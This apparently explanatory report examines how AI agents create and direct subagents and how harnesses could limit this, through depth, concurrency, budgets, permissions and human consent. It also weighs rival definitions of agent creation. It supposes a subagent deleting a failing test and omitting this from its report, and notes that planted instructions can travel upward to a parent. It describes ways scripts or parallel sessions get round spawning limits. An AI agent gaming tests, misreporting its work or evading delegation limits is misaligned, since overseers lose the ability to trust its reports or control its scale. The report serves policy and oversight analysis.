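# Restricting AI agents from creating and directing other AI agents

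## How one AI agent creates and directs others

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools, so that the model chooses its own next steps toward a goal. Several products now let an agent start other agents, give each one a task and combine their results, often without a person checking the steps in between. A restriction might cap how many agents one agent may start, cap how many run at once, or forbid an agent to start any. Software companies already set such limits, mostly to hold down cost and stop runaway loops. A limit could also be meant to slow the growth of AI labor, especially the labor that goes into AI research.

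### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a bare model has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. A model's context window is the text it can draw on while producing an answer. The window has a fixed size and must hold the instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of any files the model has read and the results of its earlier actions. The model can't use anything outside the window until software puts it back in.

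To act, the model makes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as search the web, run code or query another model. The model only writes the request, and the software around it, usually called the harness, carries it out. The harness also keeps the model's records and applies limits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of its own coding product, Claude Code, which is the harness for the Claude model inside it. The harness supplies access to files, the ability to run commands, the permission checks and the loop that chains one action to the next.

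A harness typically communicates with its model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The harness sends the current context, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context again. An agent fixing a bug may repeat this loop a hundred times before it stops.

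Harnesses vary widely in how they arrange the loop. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Their control schemes ranged from fixed pipelines to tree search, and their tool sets from zero to 37 tools. Every agent that gave the model any autonomy could read, search, edit and execute code. Rombaut also noted that delegation to subagents was emerging as a separate tool. The 13 agents first appeared between June 2023 and March 2025, and the study excluded Claude Code and other closed-source products, so it shows delegation at an early stage.

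Agents delegate through tools because that is how they act in general. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defines an agent in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He lists calling another agent among the ordinary side effects of an agent's work, along with changing a file or making a payment. To create another agent, an agent needs only a tool for doing so and a harness that carries out the call.

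### One spawn, step by step

Suppose a company wants to replace an old library for handling dates and times with a newer one throughout its code base. An engineer gives the job to an agent. This is the root agent, the one that a person or a scheduled job started. It searches the code, finds 240 files that use the old library and sorts them into twelve groups by the part of the product they belong to, such as billing, invoicing or the calendar. It then works as an orchestrator, an agent that divides work, assigns it to other agents and combines their results. It will assign each group of files to a subagent, an agent that has its own context and a task set by its parent, the agent that started it.

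The root agent first writes a brief. Anthropic's engineers, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, advise giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries for its task. The root agent might tell the billing subagent to replace every call to the old library in the 20 billing files, change no other files, run the billing tests, and report which files it changed and which calls had no equivalent. If the root agent has discovered that the two libraries handle time zones differently but leaves that out of the brief, the subagent will have to discover it again or will miss it.

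The root agent then makes a tool call containing the brief, and the harness starts a new model run. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a new subagent in Claude Code receives its own standing instructions, the brief, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. It does not receive the engineer's conversation with the root agent or the files the root agent has read. The harness also gives the subagent a set of tools, which a developer can narrow, for instance by withholding file-editing tools from a subagent whose job is to review. In a migration, the harness can give each subagent an isolated copy of the repository so that their edits do not conflict.

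A subagent can be as capable as its parent. In Claude Code, a developer-defined subagent runs on the same model as its parent unless the developer or the parent picks another, perhaps a cheaper one. OpenAI offers a comparable feature through its API. It gives every agent in a group the same model and tools, and automatically adds an instruction stating that all of them are "equally intelligent and capable".

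The billing subagent works through its own loop. It opens the 20 files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again, while eleven other subagents do the same with their own groups. If the billing code contains a tangled module for tax deadlines, the billing subagent can write a brief for that module and start another subagent to handle it, which adds a level to the tree. Claude Code permits this by default, up to a set depth.

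When the subagent finishes, it returns a short report that it changed 20 files, the tests pass, and two calls need a decision. The root agent usually receives nothing else. ClickHouse's *Subagents*, the documentation for a database company's agent-building tool, says the parent receives only the child's final answer and none of its intermediate steps. Anthropic presents it as a benefit that long test logs and search results stay in the subagent's context while a summary goes back.

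This saving leaves the parent dependent on the child's account of its own work. If the billing subagent made a failing test pass by deleting the test, and left this out of its report, the root agent would find out only by inspecting the files. A related problem is that a subagent may have read web pages or files in which somebody planted instructions, and could pass those instructions to the parent in its report. To guard against this, Anthropic's Claude Code scans each final report before the parent reads it, marks text that imitates the harness's own messages, and labels the returned result as subagent output that carries no authority from the user. The scan does not check whether the content is malicious, and it would not catch the deleted test.

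Finally, the root agent combines the results. It reads the twelve reports and notices that the billing and invoicing subagents handled the same time-zone problem in incompatible ways. It can send one of them back to work. Claude Code lets a parent resume a finished subagent with its full history, and OpenAI's API has an action for assigning a further task to an existing agent. The root agent then runs the complete test suite and writes one summary for the engineer.

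Some designs give the new agent more context. In Claude Code, a new agent created as a fork inherits the parent's whole conversation, and in OpenAI's API the parent chooses how much of its context to pass on. People can sometimes see more than the parent does. In Claude Code's larger runs, covered below, a user can open any agent and read its brief, recent tool calls and result. OpenAI's design shows developers less. The developer's application receives a record that one agent created another, with the new agent's name, but OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents, and its sample output shows the brief encrypted too.

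### Run-time spawning and fixed chains

In the migration, the root agent decided while it was running that the job needed twelve subagents. This is an example of spawning, which here means that one agent starts another by its own decision while it runs. Many systems contain several agents without spawning, because a person has set the sequence beforehand. ClickHouse offers both arrangements and recommends an "agent chain", a predefined graph of agents that run in a fixed order, when the route from one agent to the next never changes.

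An engineer could build the migration as a chain of three agents, one to list the files, one to convert them and one to test the result. Each would run its own loop and choose its own tool calls, but anyone could tell from the program how many agents there would be before it ran. With run-time spawning, the number depends on what the root agent finds and how it judges the work, so the same request might produce four subagents on one run and forty on another. That judgment can be poor. Willison quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that early versions of their research system would start 50 subagents for simple queries. The engineers relied mainly on rewriting the prompts to correct this and similar errors.

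Prompts are still a common way to adjust when an agent creates subagents. OpenAI suggests two sample instructions that a developer might give the root agent. One tells it not to create subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them or for parallel work. The other tells it to use subagents whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality. With either instruction, the model still has to interpret the wording and decide whether to create subagents.

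A newer design falls between spawning and a fixed chain. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, the model writes a short program that lays out the whole job, and the harness executes it. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude decides turn by turn what runs next when it uses ordinary subagents, while in a workflow the script determines this. The document's sample script starts one agent to list the files in a folder, then another agent for each file. A similar script for the migration would launch 240 converting agents without containing the number 240, because the number of agents depends on the first agent's list. The plan is as fixed as a chain, but a model wrote it. Depending on the permission settings, Claude Code asks the user to approve every such run, asks only the first time, or starts at once.

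### Why developers use subagents

Much of the appeal of subagents is that they keep each agent's context window smaller. Every file an agent reads and every false start it makes stays in the window, and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* warns that this slows responses and raises costs. An agent that converted all 240 files by itself would still have the billing code in its window while it worked on the calendar. With twelve subagents, each one's window holds only its own part of the work, and the root agent's window holds twelve summaries.

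Subagents also work at the same time. In Anthropic's example, three subagents each update one file and finish in roughly the time it takes to update one. This works when the pieces are independent, as most files in a library migration are, but not when each step needs the full output of the step before or when two agents must edit the same file. OpenAI gives much the same advice, and adds that parallel agents help little when one slow outside operation takes up most of the time.

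The other common reason to create a subagent is to get a second opinion. Once the twelve groups are done, the root agent could start a thirteenth subagent just to look for time-zone errors. This reviewer has no record of what the others chose or why. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the advantage is one of judgment, because the reviewer did not choose the implementation and can criticize it without contradicting its own work. The slides also caution that isolation is "not a magic quality multiplier". A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agents it reviews may well share their blind spots, even with a clean context.

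Each subagent uses additional computing power, part of it on gathering information its parent already had, so both companies recommend a single agent for small jobs and for jobs whose steps must be done in order. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly be done in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. But the company now promotes large code migrations as a leading use for its workflows. A later section covers measurements of how much teams of agents gain over a single agent.

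### What current products offer

A developer using OpenAI's multi-agent API only has to add one setting to an ordinary request to let the root agent create a tree of subagents. Agents can create a subagent with an initial task, send a message to an existing agent, assign more work to one, wait for updates, interrupt another agent's turn, and list the agents in the tree with their status. OpenAI's servers carry out these actions, so the developer's program never has to start or schedule an agent. Each agent's name records its ancestry like a file path, so a tester created by a reviewer that the root agent created is named "/root/reviewer/tester". The feature is in beta and works with OpenAI's recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. By default only a few subagents run at once, but the developer can raise that number.

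Claude Code offers several arrangements of agents, which differ in size. Ordinary subagents suit a few delegated tasks at a time. In an agent team, a lead agent supervises a handful of longer-running agents that can also message one another. Dynamic workflows are the largest. Anthropic says they use dozens to hundreds of agents per run and gives a 500-file migration as one example. Its launch announcement, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, claims that work normally planned in quarters now finishes in days, but a vendor's description of its own product is a poor basis for estimating a speedup. Anthropic's follow-up post, *A harness for every task* (2026), is more relevant to restrictions because it says Claude can now write its own harness, the software that organizes the agents, for the task at hand.

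A user can also let the model choose the scale. Claude Code has a setting called ultracode under which Claude plans a workflow for every substantive task without being asked, and one instruction from the user can lead to several workflows in a row. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), an independent reference work, describes how Claude Code can delegate to up to a thousand copies of itself in a single run, which matches Anthropic's limit. In ClickHouse's tool, a switch on a settings page controls whether an agent may create copies of itself.

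### From more agents to more research labor

An agent follows the same steps to spawn subagents whatever the task. The root agent in the example divided up 240 files, but an agent at an AI company could divide up a research program, giving one subagent a training method to test, another a fault in the data to trace, and a third the job of checking both sets of results. If agents can do AI research and create more agents, research labor can grow without hiring. Doubling the number of human researchers takes a company months or years of recruiting and training, while an orchestrator can double its subagents by making more tool calls, within the limits set by the harness and the supply of inference compute, the computing power used to run models. If the research leads to models that are more capable or cheaper to run, the same budget buys more research labor, which can then improve the models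 further.

A limit on spawning would affect one step in this process, where agents create more agents without a person deciding that they should. It might not slow the process, because an engineer could still launch a thousand agents with a short script. Progress may also depend more on computing power, or on how fast people can check results, than on the number of agents.

The second question is whether anyone can define such a limit. Suppose the harness in the migration refused every request for a subagent. The root agent could still write a small program that sent each of the 240 files to a language model through an ordinary API, with instructions for converting it, and collected the converted files. The harness would record an agent running some code, and anyone applying a rule against creating agents would have to decide whether the root agent had created any.

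## The kinds of limit and what each one bounds

A harness can limit subagents because an agent has to request each one through a tool call. When the root agent in the date-library migration requests a billing subagent, the harness can refuse, attach conditions, or wait for a person to approve. Existing products mostly refuse when a count gets too high, but they count different things, such as levels in the tree, agents running at once, or money spent. Most of these limits don't cap the total work an agent can delegate. They also cover only the subagents the harness starts, not a script's own calls to a model.

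### Bans on spawning

The bluntest limit is to take away the tool that starts subagents. A Claude Code user can deny the model this tool, and Anthropic says the model then can't delegate to any subagents. A developer can also leave the tool off one subagent's tool list, so that a reviewer, for instance, has to do all of its reviewing itself. An organization's administrators can turn off dynamic workflows with a separate setting.

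A ban allows no subagents in a session. The root agent can still convert all 240 files but must use a single context window. The engineer can also open twelve sessions and give each root agent one group of files, which produces much the same team without spawning.

Some bans apply only to certain kinds of subagent. A developer who runs Claude Code with a custom root agent can list the types of subagent it may start, say a worker and a researcher, and the harness will block any other type. Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition, so the subagent can start any type within the depth limit.

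Other settings determine whether the user or the model initiates delegation. OpenAI lets ChatGPT delegate to subagents on its own at its highest setting, Ultra, while at lower settings users have to ask for parallel work. This rule doesn't limit how many subagents ChatGPT can create once a user has asked. Anthropic's size setting for dynamic workflows does address the number of agents, but Anthropic describes it as an advisory guideline, not an enforced cap. Since July 24, 2026, the default has been for Claude to aim for fewer than 15 agents.

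### Depth and fan-out

Depth is the number of levels of subagents below the root agent, and fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent starts directly. The migration had a fan-out of twelve. Its depth was one until the billing subagent started a helper for the tax module, which increased the depth to two.

Suppose every agent above the bottom level starts b subagents, and the tree has d levels below the root. The levels then hold 1, b, b² and so on up to b^d agents. Call the total N. Multiplying N by b raises every term by one power, so when N is subtracted from bN everything cancels except b^(d+1) − 1. Dividing by b − 1 gives the size of the full tree, root included:

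N = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

If b is 1, the formula does not apply, and the tree is simply a chain of d + 1 agents.

| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 364 |
| 5 | 6 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,111 | 111,111 |
| 20 | 21 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |

Most agents in a full tree are at the lowest level. With a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 5, that level holds 3,125 of the 3,906 agents, so lowering the depth to 4 leaves 781. Lowering the fan-out to 4 instead leaves 1,365.

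The formula gives a ceiling only when a harness caps both depth and fan-out. If depth is capped at one but fan-out is unlimited, a root agent can start a thousand subagents. If fan-out is capped at two but depth is unlimited, the number of agents can double at each level for as long as they keep delegating.

A depth cap reliably stops a chain in which each agent passes its whole task to the next. Models sometimes delegate this way. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had made Claude Code's agents less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent. Under a cap of five, such a chain ends at the fifth subagent, which has to do the work itself because the harness withholds the spawning tool from it.

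The defaults in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines, closely match the 3,906 case. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, subagents can delegate through depth 5, and each agent can have at most five active children. A parent can start another child when one finishes, so 3,906 limits how many agents can exist in one tree at once but not the total created over time. An operator can raise the five to 20, for which the table gives more than three million agents. In practice, the cost of running the models or their suppliers' limits on requests would stop a tree long before that size.

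ClickHouse's agent builder lets a developer list at most ten subagents for each parent, and a single run may load at most 50 different ones. As ClickHouse describes them, these limits differ from a fan-out cap because they apply to which agents a parent can call, not how often it calls them. A parent with one subagent on its list could presumably call it repeatedly. ClickHouse also caps depth at five steps from the root agent.

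### How many run at once and how many run in all

A concurrency cap limits how many agents can run at the same time. In Claude Code, the default is 20 subagents per session, regardless of how they are nested. Once the cap is reached, a request for another subagent fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. Spawning works again when the number running drops.

A cap of 20 concurrent subagents per session limits how many run at any moment, but not how many run over a day. If each task takes half an hour, a session can run up to 960 subagents a day (20 × 48). If each takes six minutes, it can run 4,800. The cap does limit total agent time to 480 hours a day per session (20 × 24), but a model that works twice as fast can do twice as much in that time.

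Anthropic documents three exceptions to the cap of 20, even within one session. The harness does not check the limit when a parent resumes a finished subagent, so resumed subagents can push the number running above 20. Agents in dynamic workflows and agent teams follow separate limits. Under ultracode, the automatic-workflow setting, the harness does not enforce the cap on ordinary subagents.

None of these limits caps the number of root agents. An engineer who keeps ten sessions open can have 200 subagents running and, with half-hour tasks, 9,600 runs a day. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) introduced messages between Claude Code sessions, which Claude can send when the user asks or on its own initiative. Several root agents can therefore coordinate while each has its own allowance of subagents. In its desktop app, Anthropic limits how many messages a session can send to the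 user's other sessions before the user types again. It raised that limit from 10 to 20 in November 2026.

A cap on total spawns counts every subagent started, including those that have finished. It is the most direct way to bound how many subagents a session can create. Claude Code's dynamic workflows cap both concurrent and total agents, and *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, an independent guide, gives the limits as 16 at once and 1,000 per run. The effect of a total cap depends heavily on the unit it applies to. Under a per-run cap of 1,000, three workflows in a row could use 3,000 agents. A cap on spawns also doesn't limit how long each subagent works, so a parent that has used up its allowance can give longer tasks to the subagents it already has.

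A harness can also limit how often agents start. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a system that runs AI agents in response to events in a code repository. The system waits ten seconds between agent assignments, so assigning five agents takes about 40 seconds. This delay prevents a sudden burst and gives a person some time to notice a fault. It is a loose limit on the total amount of labor, since it still allows 8,640 assignments a day.

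### A budget shared by the whole tree

A harness can limit what agents use, usually measured in money or tokens, instead of how many agents there are. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes. If every agent in the tree draws on the same budget, that budget caps their total use whatever the shape of the tree. A root agent with 100,000 tokens may use them all itself or divide them among fifty subagents, but the total cannot exceed 100,000.

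OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can apply one token budget to all the subagents in a session. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, describes how the harness adds up the input and output of every subagent. In the post's example, the parent receives a warning when 5,000 tokens remain, assigns one last subtask, and has its turn cut off when the budget runs out. Such an abrupt stop can leave a migration from one date library to another half finished, with the code base using both.

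Token budgets and dollar budgets limit agents differently. According to Vaughan, text that the model's supplier has stored from an earlier request costs 90 percent less but still counts in full toward the token budget. A tree whose agents all reread the same files would therefore use up a token budget sooner than one would expect from its bill. If the price of running a model halves, a dollar budget pays for twice as many tokens, so a dollar cap meant to hold AI labor at a fixed level would need regular revision as prices change.

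A shared budget works only if the harness counts every descendant's usage against it. Claude Code lets a user set a maximum spend in dollars, but for a time that maximum did not stop background subagents. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* that the July 21 release fixed this. Once a session reaches its maximum, the harness now refuses new subagents and stops any background ones still running.

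A limit on each agent does not limit the tree as a whole. Claude Code can cap the number of turns a subagent takes, and OpenClaw's sample configuration stops each subagent after 15 minutes. In a full OpenClaw tree, 3,905 subagents running for 15 minutes each could still work for a total of about 976 hours. To bound the total, the harness has to subtract each child's allowance from its parent's. If the root agent has ten hours and gives the billing subagent two, the root keeps eight, and the billing subagent can pass on no more than two.

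### Permissions that may only shrink

The same idea can apply to what an agent may do. Under a rule of shrinking permissions, a child receives some or all of its parent's permissions and no others. If the root agent may edit the code but not publish it, the billing subagent can't publish it, and neither can any helper it starts. Enforcing the rule between each parent and child is enough to keep every agent in the tree within the root agent's permissions.

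Unlike a budget, a permission isn't used up when a parent agent passes it on. A parent that gives away two hours has two hours fewer, but a parent that gives away the right to read a folder keeps that right and can give it to a thousand subagents. Limiting permissions therefore limits the harm a tree of agents can do, but it limits the tree's size only when the permission is the permission to spawn. A depth cap can work this way, with the root agent allowed three levels below it, its children two, its grandchildren one, and the agents at the bottom none.

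Claude Code follows the rule in part. A subagent can skip all permission prompts only if the main session does, and an ordinary subagent stays in read-only planning mode when the main session is in it. A message from another agent never counts as the user's approval. But Anthropic describes ways to give a subagent more access or freedom than the main session. A developer can connect a subagent to an outside tool, such as a web browser, that the main session lacks. A developer can also define a subagent that edits without asking the user, even if the main session asks before each edit. Both depend on the subagent's definition, a file that a person writes or asks Claude to write.

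OpenClaw applies the rule by default but lets the operator make a specific exception. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* gives the example of an intake agent that can't run commands or edit files. The operator may let it hand work to a named coding agent that can do both. The exception exempts the coding agent only from the intake agent's own restrictions. Restrictions on the whole installation still apply, and the coding agent can't pass the exception on to a third agent. The intake agent, which reads messages from strangers, therefore can't run commands itself. But because it writes the coding agent's instructions, a stranger who misleads it might still get the coding agent to run a harmful command.

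Both products also withhold certain tools from subagents, even when their parents have them. OpenClaw's subagents can never schedule jobs, so they cannot use a scheduled job to start a new root agent later. Claude Code gives the tool that starts a dynamic workflow only to the main session and its forks, which inherit the main session's exact tools.

### A person's consent

The strictest limit short of a ban is to require a person to approve each new agent. The number of subagents can then grow only as fast as people approve them, and the person can refuse an agent because of its instructions as well as to keep the number down. The effect of this limit depends largely on how much time approval takes and how carefully people read what they approve.

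Current products rarely ask for approval of each agent. When Claude Code asks about a dynamic workflow, the user sees the planned phases and can read the script, then approves the whole run. Even a user who reads the script closely may not learn how many agents will run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows no approval prompt for the workflow when another program runs it without a person present.

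A model often approves requests for ordinary subagents in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews tool calls for safety so that the user does not have to. Anthropic announced in its August notes that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026. The interface used to print a line under every subagent request stating that the classifier had allowed it, but Anthropic removed that line as redundant on August 17.

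Digital certificates could make a consent rule harder to evade. Every subagent would have to carry a signed record of its task, tools, budget and expiry date, and services such as code repositories would check the signature before accepting a request. The rule could let a parent agent sign for its children, provided that each certificate granted no more than the parent's own. A repository could then trace the billing subagent's authority back to the engineer and reject any request that exceeded it. This would prevent permissions from growing as agents delegate, even between companies whose products use different harnesses, but it would not limit the number of subagents, because a program can quickly sign thousands of certificates.

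The rule could instead require a person to sign each subagent's certificate with a key that no agent can use. Participating services would then reject any subagent that a parent agent started without a person's signature. Someone who signed one certificate a minute for eight hours would admit 480 subagents, half of the 960 that Claude Code's concurrency cap allows with half-hour tasks. However, a signature proves only that a person approved the subagent, not that they understood its brief, and a service that doesn't check certificates would still accept unsigned agents.

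The law has long applied a consent rule to human agents. An agent in this sense is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Section 3.15 of the third Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of United States agency law, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. The agent has actual authority if the principal has told the agent, or led the agent reasonably to believe, that the appointment is allowed. The agent has apparent authority if the principal has led outsiders reasonably to believe that it is allowed. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

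This is weaker than requiring a signature for each subagent. A homeowner who hires a firm to sell a house may agree at the outset that the firm can use other brokers, and the firm then does not have to ask about each one. The nearest equivalent in software is a user leaving the spawning tool switched on. The law also does not limit how many subagents an agent with this authority may appoint.

The comparison fails because an AI agent cannot be held liable for the subagents it appoints. A firm that appoints a careless broker may have to pay the homeowner, which gives it a reason to choose well and to supervise. An AI agent has no money to lose and no legal standing, so the rule does not govern AI subagents directly. If the billing subagent corrupts the invoices, any liability falls on a person or a company. A consent rule for AI agents would therefore need another way to create an incentive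 to supervise.

### What products allow by default

| Product | Levels below the root agent | Other default limits | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagents | 3 | 20 running per session, no limit on the total | Anthropic |
| Codex | 1 | 6 agent threads open at once | OpenAI |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children per agent, 8 running for each agent that spawns | OpenClaw |
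| ClickHouse | 5 | 10 subagents listed per parent, 50 different ones per run | ClickHouse |

These are the makers' published defaults, and users can change many of them. A Claude Code user can set the limit on running subagents to any positive whole number. OpenClaw's operators can lower the depth limit but can't raise it above five. Codex has the strictest default depth limit, since a root agent can start subagents but those subagents can't start any of their own.

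The products also differ in whether the agents in a tree share a limit. Claude Code's limit of 20 applies to the whole session. OpenClaw allows each agent five children of its own, and agents further down the tree do not count toward the root agent's five. OpenClaw's limit therefore permits a far larger tree, even though the number is lower.

The makers mostly say they set these limits to keep a single job from getting out of control. Anthropic wrote that its depth cap was meant "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", and that its concurrency cap was meant to stop one message from starting an unlimited number of background agents. OpenClaw gives "runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator" as the reason for its limit on children. *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026) lists runaway nesting, in which nothing stopped a child from creating grandchildren indefinitely, as one of three problems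 that OpenAI's redesign of Codex addressed. None of these explanations mentions the pace of AI research or of AI labor in general, so a default that looks low is not evidence that its maker wanted to slow either one.

Claude Code's limits changed several times in the summer of 2026. Until June, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a subagent could not start another, so every tree had a single level below the root. Anthropic's June 10 release, *v2.1.172*, allowed five levels, and its *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) presented nesting as one of that week's main features. On July 17 Anthropic added a cap of 200 subagents per session "to stop runaway delegation loops", though a user could reset the count by clearing the conversation. On July 21 it added the limit of 20 running at once and turned nesting off by default, which returned the depth to one. Three days later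 it set the default depth to three, which is still the default in the current documentation.

The present defaults allow deeper trees than Claude Code did before June, but they are tighter than those of late June and early July, when the depth limit was five and neither the session cap nor the limit of 20 existed. Anthropic appears to have opened the feature widely, found that some sessions got out of hand, and then looked for settings that would prevent this without hindering ordinary use.

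On August 7, three weeks after introducing the cap of 200, Anthropic removed it so that long-running sessions could keep starting new subagents. It was the only one of these limits that bounded the total number of ordinary subagents a session could start. A company that wants to control runaway jobs can do without such a cap, because the limits on depth and on concurrent agents catch most of them. But a limit meant to slow the growth of AI labor would have to apply in long, productive sessions, the kind for which Anthropic removed this one.

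## What counts as creating or directing another agent

Claude Code can cap running subagents at 20 because Anthropic has chosen to count the runs that its own harness starts when a model requests a subagent. A limit meant to slow the growth of AI labor would have to work across products with different ways of counting agents, and some developers would have a reason to look for ways around it. Such a limit needs a definition that settles whether a script counts if it sends the 240 files of the date-library migration straight to a language model.

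### Creating and directing

An agent creates another agent when it starts a model run that would not otherwise exist, and directs one when it gives that agent work and uses the results. The root agent in the migration did both, since it started the billing subagent and told it what to do. If the engineer had already opened twelve sessions, the root agent could have directed twelve agents without creating any, by sending each session a group of files. An agent can also create another without directing it, for example by starting a nightly run, writing its instructions once and never reading what it produces.

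Creation forms a tree, because each agent has one creator. A tree of N agents, including the root, has N − 1 creation links. Direction can run between any two agents that can reach each other, which allows up to N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The migration's root agent and twelve subagents have 12 creation links and 78 possible pairs. With 1,200 agents, there are 1,199 links and 719,400 possible pairs. Limits on depth and fan-out apply only to the tree, so work passed between two existing agents counts toward neither limit.

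A limit on creation restricts the number of agents that other agents can start, but it doesn't apply to agents that people start. A company whose staff had launched ten thousand agents could put one in charge of the rest without breaking a ban on agents creating other agents.

### Four definitions

A rule could define creating another agent as calling a tool that the harness's maker has designated for starting agents. Most of the product limits in the previous section work this way.

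A structural definition would count every model run that has a context and loop separate from the root agent's, regardless of which tool started the run or who decided to start it.

A functional definition covers directing as well as creating. It applies when an agent gives another model or agent a task and uses the result in further work before any person has reviewed it.

Under a resource-based definition, a limit would apply when the inference compute used per human decision exceeds some threshold, which removes the need to define "agent".

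Eight cases from the migration can help compare them. The root agent might start the billing subagent with the spawn tool. It might ask how the two libraries differ, using a search tool that itself uses a model to read web pages and write the answer. It might write a program that sends a model a separate request for each file in a table. It might message an agent that a colleague already has running, or send a request to an agent at another company, such as the supplier of the payments software. The engineer might set up a fixed chain of agents beforehand. For one difficult file, a single model might produce 100 versions and select the best. Or the root agent might schedule itself to run again at midnight and finish the job.

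| Case | Interface | Structure | Function | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawn tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counts all the subagent's use |
| Search tool that uses a model | No | Only if that model runs in a loop | Yes | Counts a small amount |
| One model request per row | No | No | Yes | Counts every request |
| Message to a running agent | No | No | Yes | Counts the work, perhaps under another person's decision |
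| Another company's agent | No | Depends on how that company built it | Yes | Counts only what that company reports |
| Fixed chain laid out by a person | No | Yes | No, a person set the tasks | Counts the whole chain |
| 100 answers, one selected | No | No | Unclear | Counts about 100 times one answer |
| Agent schedules its own later run | No | Yes | Yes | Counts only if linked to the original decision |

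### Counting calls to a spawn tool

The interface definition is the easiest to enforce because a harness can log each call to the spawn tool, and an auditor can check the log without judging what each call did. It covers many trivial uses, such as a subagent that reads one long test log and returns the line with the error, but misses the other seven cases in the table.

The coverage of a rule that names specific tools also depends on how a company designs its product. In Claude Code, ordinary subagents and dynamic workflows start through different tools, so a rule that named only one would not cover the other. A company could move the whole feature into a general tool for running code, leaving no spawn tool to regulate. A rule could name more tools, including the scheduling tools that OpenClaw already withholds from subagents, but no list will include a program that the agent writes for itself.

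### Counting runs with their own context and loop

The structural definition covers the midnight run whichever tool the agent used to schedule it. It also covers the engineer's fixed chain, even if the chain has only three agents and the engineer chose all of them. An exemption for chains that people design would exclude the engineer's chain, but anyone applying the rule would then have to find out who decided on each run, which they could not tell from the run's structure. A dynamic workflow, whose plan a model writes, would be hard to classify under such an exemption.

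The row-by-row program falls outside the definition because the model answers each request once and stops. If a few more lines of code made the program carry out any tool call in the model's answer and send back the result, it would be starting 240 agents.

Some designs lie between those two versions. For example, the program might run the tests once and send any failures back for a single repair. Rombaut lists this cycle of generating, testing and repairing among five basic loops in coding agents, and finds that 11 of the 13 agents studied combine more than one. Moatless Tools, one of the 13, searches a tree of possible fixes. Each branch has its own sequence of steps, so one inspector might count one agent and another might count dozens.

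Systems without a loop can also do serious work. Rombaut cites a 2025 paper on Agentless, a coding system that goes through fixed stages of finding a fault, generating candidate repairs and ranking them. Its developers reported that it could match or beat looping agents on a benchmark of real problems from GitHub. That comparison used much weaker models than today's, so looping agents may well perform better than Agentless now. Still, a developer facing a structural rule could use a loop-free design, and might lose very little on a task like converting 240 similar files.

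### Asking who sets the tasks and who reviews them

The functional definition comes closest to what a limit on AI labor would target, which is agents organizing other agents' work with nobody checking the steps. It treats a new subagent the same as a colleague's agent that is already running. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) takes a similar approach to permissions. It starts from contract law, where a delegator passes a duty to a delegate, who must perform it for a third party. In the paper's system, the party taking an action may be a person, an agent acting for that person, or an agent that another agent spawned. Before an agent can open a document or change code, the software checks that the agent holds a valid delegation for that action.

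The weakness of this method for a rule about AI labor is that the check happens only when an agent requests a protected resource. A model that receives a file as text and returns the converted text makes no such request, so the row-by-row program would go unchecked unless access to the model were itself a protected resource.

The functional definition also covers much ordinary software. When the search tool's model writes a summary and the root agent uses it, an agent has set a task for a model and nobody has reviewed the answer. The same happens when an agent uses a translation service or a tool that reads text from a scanned invoice. On a loose reading, the definition even covers the classifier that checks tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode, although the harness, not an agent, sends it the calls to check.

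Larger uses can be harmless too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the July 2026 incident discussed below. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. It had a model read every context window twelve times, looking for a different kind of behavior each time. Since each transcript fills at least one context window, this took at least 15,600 requests, much like the program that sends one request per row. Other agents then analyzed the flagged passages, often managing large nested trees of subagents. METR says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without this help.

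The reach of the functional definition depends mostly on what counts as "reviewed". An engineer who approves twelve briefs in twenty seconds has arguably reviewed them, and the twelve subagents would then fall outside the rule. A thousand subagents might also fall outside it if the engineer reads their combined summary at the end. Proposed red lines that refer to human approval have the same gap, as a later section explains. The engineer could also write the tasks in advance as a fixed chain with a thousand converting agents. The chain might produce the same output as a thousand spawned subagents, but no agent would have set a task.

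### Measuring compute per human decision

The resource definition can be written as a ratio:

r = C / H

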